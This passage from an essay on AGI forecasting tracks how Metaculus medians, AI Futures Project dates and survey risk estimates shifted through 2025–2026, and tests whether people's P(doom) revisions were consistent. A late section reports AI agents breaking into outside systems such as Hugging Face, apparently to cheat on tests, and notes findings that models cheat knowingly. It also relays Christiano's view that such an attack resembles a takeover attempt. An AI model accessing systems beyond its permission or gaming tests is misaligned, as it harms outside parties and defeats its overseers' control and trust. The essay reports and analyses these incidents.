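| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | Not found | November 2033 |
| March 2026 | Not found | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

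The forecaster counts on Metaculus support the order of the early rows. The harder question had 1,499 forecasters in the February copy and 1,741 in the August copy. The easier one had 1,663 in the July copy and 1,674 in the August copy. The 2026 copies round the counts to 1.8k or 1.9k, which is too coarse to show their order. But the harder question had 650 comments in the March copy and 670 in the October copy, so at least those two are in the right order. The January figure is the one Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours quoted in a podcast episode.

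In the October 2026 copy from Metaculus, the lower quartile for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy. Either the copy is older than it looks, or a quarter of the probability comes from forecasters who think a system has already met the criteria or who haven't updated their forecasts.

Much of the delay on the easier question (Anthony, 2020) may have come from time passing without weakly general AI arriving. In late December 2024, forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before September 2025. It didn't, so a consistent forecaster had to spread that 25% over later dates in proportion to the probability she had already given them. Her new median would be the date before which 62.5% of her old probability fell. That date is halfway, in probability, between the old median of October 2026 and the old upper quartile of May 2029, or roughly the end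 of 2027. By 30 October 2025, the actual median was 17 October 2027. The forecasters as a group could have reached that date without learning anything new about reasoning models.

The passage of time explains less of the change on the harder question. Its median moved three and a half years later between February 2025 and January 2026. The February forecast had a lower quartile of October 2026, so less than a quarter of its probability was on dates that had passed by January. Newcomers could have contributed to the shift, since 242 people joined between February and August 2025.

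Between October 2025 and July 2026, the easier question's median moved ten months later while the harder one's moved eight months earlier. It is hard to read that as one group of people changing its mind about how near AGI is. The easier question's median may have moved later simply because nobody had yet tested a single system on an old Atari game and the other criteria. By October 2026 both medians had moved earlier, the easier question's by about one year and the harder one's by about two.

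If someone's AGI dates followed the harder question, the rough slopes given earlier imply that she should have cut her lifetime risk estimate by about 3 to 11 points between February 2025 and January 2026, then added back 2 to 9 points by October 2026. The October 2026 median was only eight months earlier than the January 2025 median of July 2031, which justifies adding at most two points to her January 2025 estimate.

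### Why forecasters moved their dates later

R1 had left open whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems would also make models better at messier work. Wiblin explains that many people in the industry had hoped it would. They had some reason to, because training models to follow instructions had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for. Reasoning training did not carry over in the same way. Models became much better at mathematics and coding, but still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had moved his AGI date later, because it more or less ruled out one way progress could have been unexpectedly fast.

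Wiblin next argued that longer thinking had given the models a gain that companies could not repeat. Earlier models answered almost immediately, so companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute. The world does not have enough chips to increase it again to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. Relying on Ord's analysis, Wiblin attributed more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to the extra thinking time. If that is right, forecasters who extrapolated from GPT-4o through o1 to o3 treated a one-off jump as a trend.

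That left more reinforcement learning, which companies pay for once per model instead of once per question. But Ord estimated that it might use computation only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text does. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every fragment, while in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Companies had already scaled this training up from almost nothing and could not increase it another thousandfold.

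Older doubts also came back. Models didn't keep learning on the job as new employees do, and they were less useful at work than their demonstrations suggested. Software engineering is only part of AI research, so automating it might just move the bottleneck elsewhere.

Most of these are reasons to expect technical difficulty to delay AGI, and they justify the ordinary cut in a risk estimate. Weak transfer may be an exception, because it could also affect alignment. Trainers can reward honesty only where they can check it, and must hope it carries over to where they can't. If skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to booking flights, perhaps honesty won't carry over either, though the success of instruction training suggests that some kinds of good behaviour do. A forecaster who doubted that honesty would carry over could reasonably have moved her AGI date two years later and left her risk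 estimate unchanged.

### What changed in early 2026

Wiblin did not fully trust his own explanation, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had each time found something else to scale up. Even so, in January 2026 he wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027.

In February Wiblin added an update because the mood had reversed. Anthropic and OpenAI had released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and each company claimed that its model had helped develop itself. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become popular over the winter holidays. Wiblin thought opinion had probably swung too far in both directions, and he didn't know whether underlying progress had sped up. Models might have become useful enough to be worth buying. Adoption jumps when that happens, even if the models have been improving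 at a constant rate, and a forecaster who had expected that steady improvement would have little reason to change her AGI date.

Wiblin also reported corrections to the technical case for a delay. Epoch AI had replied to Ord that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about five to ten times a year, and that the one-in-a-million estimate rested on limited data from o1 and o3. OpenAI had spent about $4,500 a puzzle on ARC-AGI in late 2024 and matched the result a year later for $11 a puzzle. Several researchers told Wiblin that he had missed the main benefit of reinforcement learning. Older models failed almost every software task that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they were allowed to think, and the newer training had raised that limit.

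The fall in cost also weakens the argument that the first AGI would be too expensive to run in large numbers. A forecaster who had lowered her risk estimate for that reason should have raised it part of the way back, regardless of how she changed her dates.

### The AI Futures Project changes its dates

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, restated its dates more often than almost anyone. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. According to Wiblin, the group had also left out that improvements get harder to find as AI advances, and including this moved its dates one to two years later.

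Most of these changes to the model were not prompted by new observations, but they count in the reversal test just as a disappointing benchmark would. A reader who had adopted the old model's date and raised her risk estimate to match should have lowered that estimate by 2 to 15 points. The writers had less to reverse because their personal medians were later than the old model's. In January 2026, Lifland and his co-authors published a clarification explaining that those medians had changed gradually.

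Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* combined the date and the danger in its headline. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the writers thought the worst risks had been delayed but not eliminated. Given the rough slopes, this is sensible, since a delay of a few years postpones most of the lifetime risk and removes only a little of it. But the writers gave no number, so nobody can check whether they lowered their estimates by the right amount.

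On 2 April 2026, the dates moved back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They gave several reasons:

- METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and the new trend was faster.
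- New models, including Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend.
- Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Opus 4.6 therefore affected Kokotajlo's forecast twice, as a point on the trend and as a reason to lower the requirement. At a constant doubling time of four months, the lower requirement by itself brings the date forward by about six months, a third of his total change. Using the model in both ways is legitimate if it seemed more useful than its measured time horizon would suggest, but it counts the same evidence twice if he was impressed only because the model could do long tasks.

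They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. They reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected this by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence for it.

In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another researcher first said his timelines were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his numbers, he found they were close to Lifland's, and said his views weren't very stable on reflection. When one person revises a date by a few months, the change may just be this kind of noise.

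Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* shows how unevenly the models had improved. Its author had expected their time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's set, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, it was a third to a half as long as on METR's set, so the models' time horizon was something like 40 to 60 times as long on the easily checked tasks as on ordinary work. He still moved towards expecting faster progress, because models had become very useful despite being weak at much of the work.

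By August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* appeared, the project's dates were slightly earlier again. The project had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knew what time horizon an AI would need to count as an automated coder.

### Metaculus' questions about catastrophe

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question on whether an AI catastrophe, if there is one, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. The median fell from 45% in a copy from December 2024, with 241 forecasters, to 26% by October 2025, with 299. Forecast AGI dates moved later over roughly the same months, so at first sight these forecasters passed the reversal test.

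But the 45% may be much older than the copy that shows it. The question had gained about 3.4 forecasters a month since it opened in January 2019. At that rate, the 58 new forecasters would have taken about 17 months to join, which would date the 45% to spring 2024, before o1.

Those newcomers could also have caused most of the fall. If none of the original 241 forecasters changed their forecasts and all 58 newcomers answered below 26%, the middle forecast of the 299 would be the 92nd lowest of the original ones. In the earlier copy, the range around the median ran from 13% to 86%. That range presumably covers the middle half of the forecasts, which would put the 92nd lowest at about 30%. The extra weight on recent forecasts could account for the last few points. The newcomers probably did not all answer below 26%, but a few returning forecasters lowering their answers would have had the same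 effect.

The question is also conditional on a catastrophe, so the answer can fall while the chance of near-extinction stays the same. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone at 45%, the chance of both is 4.5%. If they later raise the 10% to 17.3% only because they think lesser catastrophes are more likely, the conditional figure drops to 26%, but the chance of near-extinction is still 4.5%.

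Metaculus' question *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) concerns the date the last human would die. The median hardly moved, from 1 March 2046 in February 2025, with 66 forecasters, to February 2046 in October, with 71. Over the same period, the median for general AI moved more than three years later. If the same people made both forecasts, they had cut the expected gap between AGI and extinction from 16 years to less than 13, apparently without a reason. More likely, most of the 66 never updated their extinction forecasts. By November 2025 the extinction median was July 2046, again with 71 forecasters.

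The forecast probability of extinction within five years of AGI fell from 2% in October 2025, with 140 forecasters, to 1% a year later, with 168. Forecast AGI dates were much earlier by then, so if anything the probability should have risen slightly. But the figures are rounded to whole numbers, so a drop from 1.5% to 1.4% would look the same.

A fairer test would use a large group and a fixed deadline. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is such a question, and by November 2025 about 1,700 people had put the chance at 1%. However, it covers every cause of extinction, and the percentage is too small to show a response to a delay. The earlier slopes, which came from people with high risk estimates, amount to roughly 1% to 8% of the estimate for each year of delay. At that rate, a three-year delay would lower a 1% estimate by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and the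 site would probably still display 1%.

### Two people who restated a risk estimate

While forecast AGI dates were moving later, one forum writer reported that his P(doom) had fallen from about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years. He called this a matter of "vibes" and said he had written the post in about half an hour. A drop that large requires evidence about five times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't.

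One of his reasons was that later dates allow more time for regulation. But even on the steepest slope, a two-year delay would only lower a 5% estimate to about 4.3%. That may overstate the effect, because the median on the harder Metaculus question was also between 2031 and 2033 when his estimate was 5%.

The rest of the fall had to come from his other reasons, some of which were new. He thought that AI revenue was spreading over more companies, which would make it harder for any of them to escape government control or pay for enormous data centres, and that the public was coming to dislike AI. Other reasons could not explain a change. For example, he noted that people have always been prone to predict the end of the world, but that was just as true when he said 5%. His list also included reasons for *more* concern, such as rivalry between the United States and China, though he admitted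 in a footnote that he might be counting this twice, since he had listed an unstable world separately.

A reader objected that it wasn't clear why these considerations should add up to a fall from 5% to 1%. The objection is right, because the forecaster had put no weights on them. Later dates would suggest a lower estimate, but his fell by about six times as much as they could justify on the steepest slope, and he did not show that the other reasons covered the difference. His revision may have been coherent, but he hadn't shown that it was.

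Another writer did show his arithmetic. In mid-2025 he had published a P(doom) of 3.38%, and a little over a year later he raised it to 17.42%. Both figures start from what he calls his inside view, which he builds from the probabilities of eleven claims that would each rule out disaster. The inside view rose from 37.5% to 42.22%. The first time, he had cut it by more than a factor of ten to allow for failed prophecies of doom, the lower estimates of superforecasters, and the silence of company heads and officials. He now regarded most of that as a mistake. The new figure gives 40% weight to his inside view and 60% to the superforecasters' 0.88% for 2050:

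$$0.4 \times 42.22\% + 0.6 \times 0.88\% \approx 17.42\%$$

If he had applied the new method to his old inside view, he would have got about 15.5%. So only about two of the 14 points came from what he had learned about AI, and the other 12 came from correcting his method. He said that the method accounted for most of the increase. If he had not shown his working, an outsider would have assumed that the events of 2026 had made him much more worried.

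He comes closest to passing the test, but his estimate was rising at the time, and he didn't attribute any of the change to a particular AGI date. The superforecasters' 0.88% is for an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a slightly different outcome from the one he estimated.

### Surveys in 2026

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from the same 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, so newcomers can't account for the changes. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

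The median forecast on the harder Metaculus question was almost the same in August 2025 and March 2026, so a change in AGI dates probably doesn't explain the rise. But the scale measures importance, and a technology can be as important as agriculture without causing deaths. The panel would have been ideal for the reversal test if the institute had also asked it about catastrophe in the same two rounds.

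The panel's experts also gave 2050 as the median year for AGI, two decades later than the Metaculus date that autumn. The institute's definition is much more demanding than Metaculus's. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. More than half of the panel must also agree that this has happened.

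The second forum writer took his superforecaster figures from another of the institute's surveys, conducted in May and June 2026. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. He noted that these were higher than in earlier rounds. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given 2.13% by 2100 for much the same outcome. The two groups were not identical, but the estimate for 2100 had changed strikingly little in four years, even though ChatGPT and all the reasoning models had come out in that time.

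AI Impacts published a new survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the respondents had answered in December 2024. That was before R1 and before forecasters moved their dates later, so the survey can't show how researchers reacted to either.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Several other incidents then occurred or came to light in which agents accessed outside systems without permission. These incidents are evidence about how dangerous AI is, so a forecaster could reasonably raise her risk estimate even while moving her AGI date later.

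Suppose that by the summer of 2026 the forecaster from the four-way example is back at a 40% chance of early AGI and a total risk of 26%. She judges the attack to be 1.5 times as likely in a world where alignment is hard as in one where it is tractable, so she raises her probability of hard alignment from 50% to 60%, and her total risk rises to 28.4%. In the autumn she raises her chance of early AGI to 60% again, which brings the total to 31.6%. Her total was 29% in early 2025, when she gave early AGI the same 60% chance, so the attack accounts for the extra 2.6 points.

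The same comparison would work for real people. The median date on the harder Metaculus question was only eight months earlier in October 2026 than in January 2025, so anyone who followed it and gave a risk estimate at both times could attribute almost all of the change in their estimate to something other than dates.

The 1.5 should be lower for someone who had already concluded from METR's work on o3 that models cheat knowingly, since the agents apparently attacked to cheat on tests. The attack also showed that agents could carry out a long, complicated operation, which is relevant to AGI dates. Any slowdown by companies or governments in response would move those dates later.

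People drew opposite conclusions from the same events. The writer whose estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% took the break-ins as weak evidence that more intelligent systems won't be more moral, but he also became more optimistic that people would notice a dangerous system in time, because the incidents were serious enough to get attention without being catastrophic. These are separate questions, so he could use the incidents as evidence on both.

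Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, was more pessimistic. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, used to run AI safety at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In three lectures in November 2026, he argued that the Hugging Face attack had followed almost the same course as an attempt at AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for full control. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate assumes no precautions, so it can't be compared directly with an ordinary P(doom), but he thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic precautions.

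### November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it would help competitors. One of Anthropic's founders agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

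Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means an AI system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The biggest single reason the group gave was METR's report. They combined its central estimate with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a figure that high by November had less than a 4% chance.

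Seeing a result they had given a 4% chance can coherently lead someone to multiply another probability by up to 25, so a large revision could be coherent. Whether it was justified depends on how reliable the estimate is. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and a speed-up of 1.3 would leave much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues checked their conclusion with several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. But these extrapolations share much of their data, nearly all of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

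In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He had already made most of the revision, and thought the others were catching up after ignoring what the companies were saying. Metaculus forecasters had also moved their medians before METR published anything. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the default.

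Lifland said his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027, and that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. He gave no new P(doom), but under the conditional risks he posted in 2022, even moving from certainty about the 2030s to certainty about the late 2020s would add only five percentage points. His alarm is consistent with such a small change because it was about the next year, and near-term risk depends far more on timelines than lifetime risk does.

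Kokotajlo is the only one of the project's writers with recent figures for both timelines and risk. In an interview that the Turkish newspaper Sözcü covered in October 2026 (*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*), he gave a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 and about a 70% chance of catastrophes such as human extinction on the current course. His dates have since moved one or two years earlier. That change would justify a new risk estimate of between 71% and 76%, and he would need a separate reason for anything higher.
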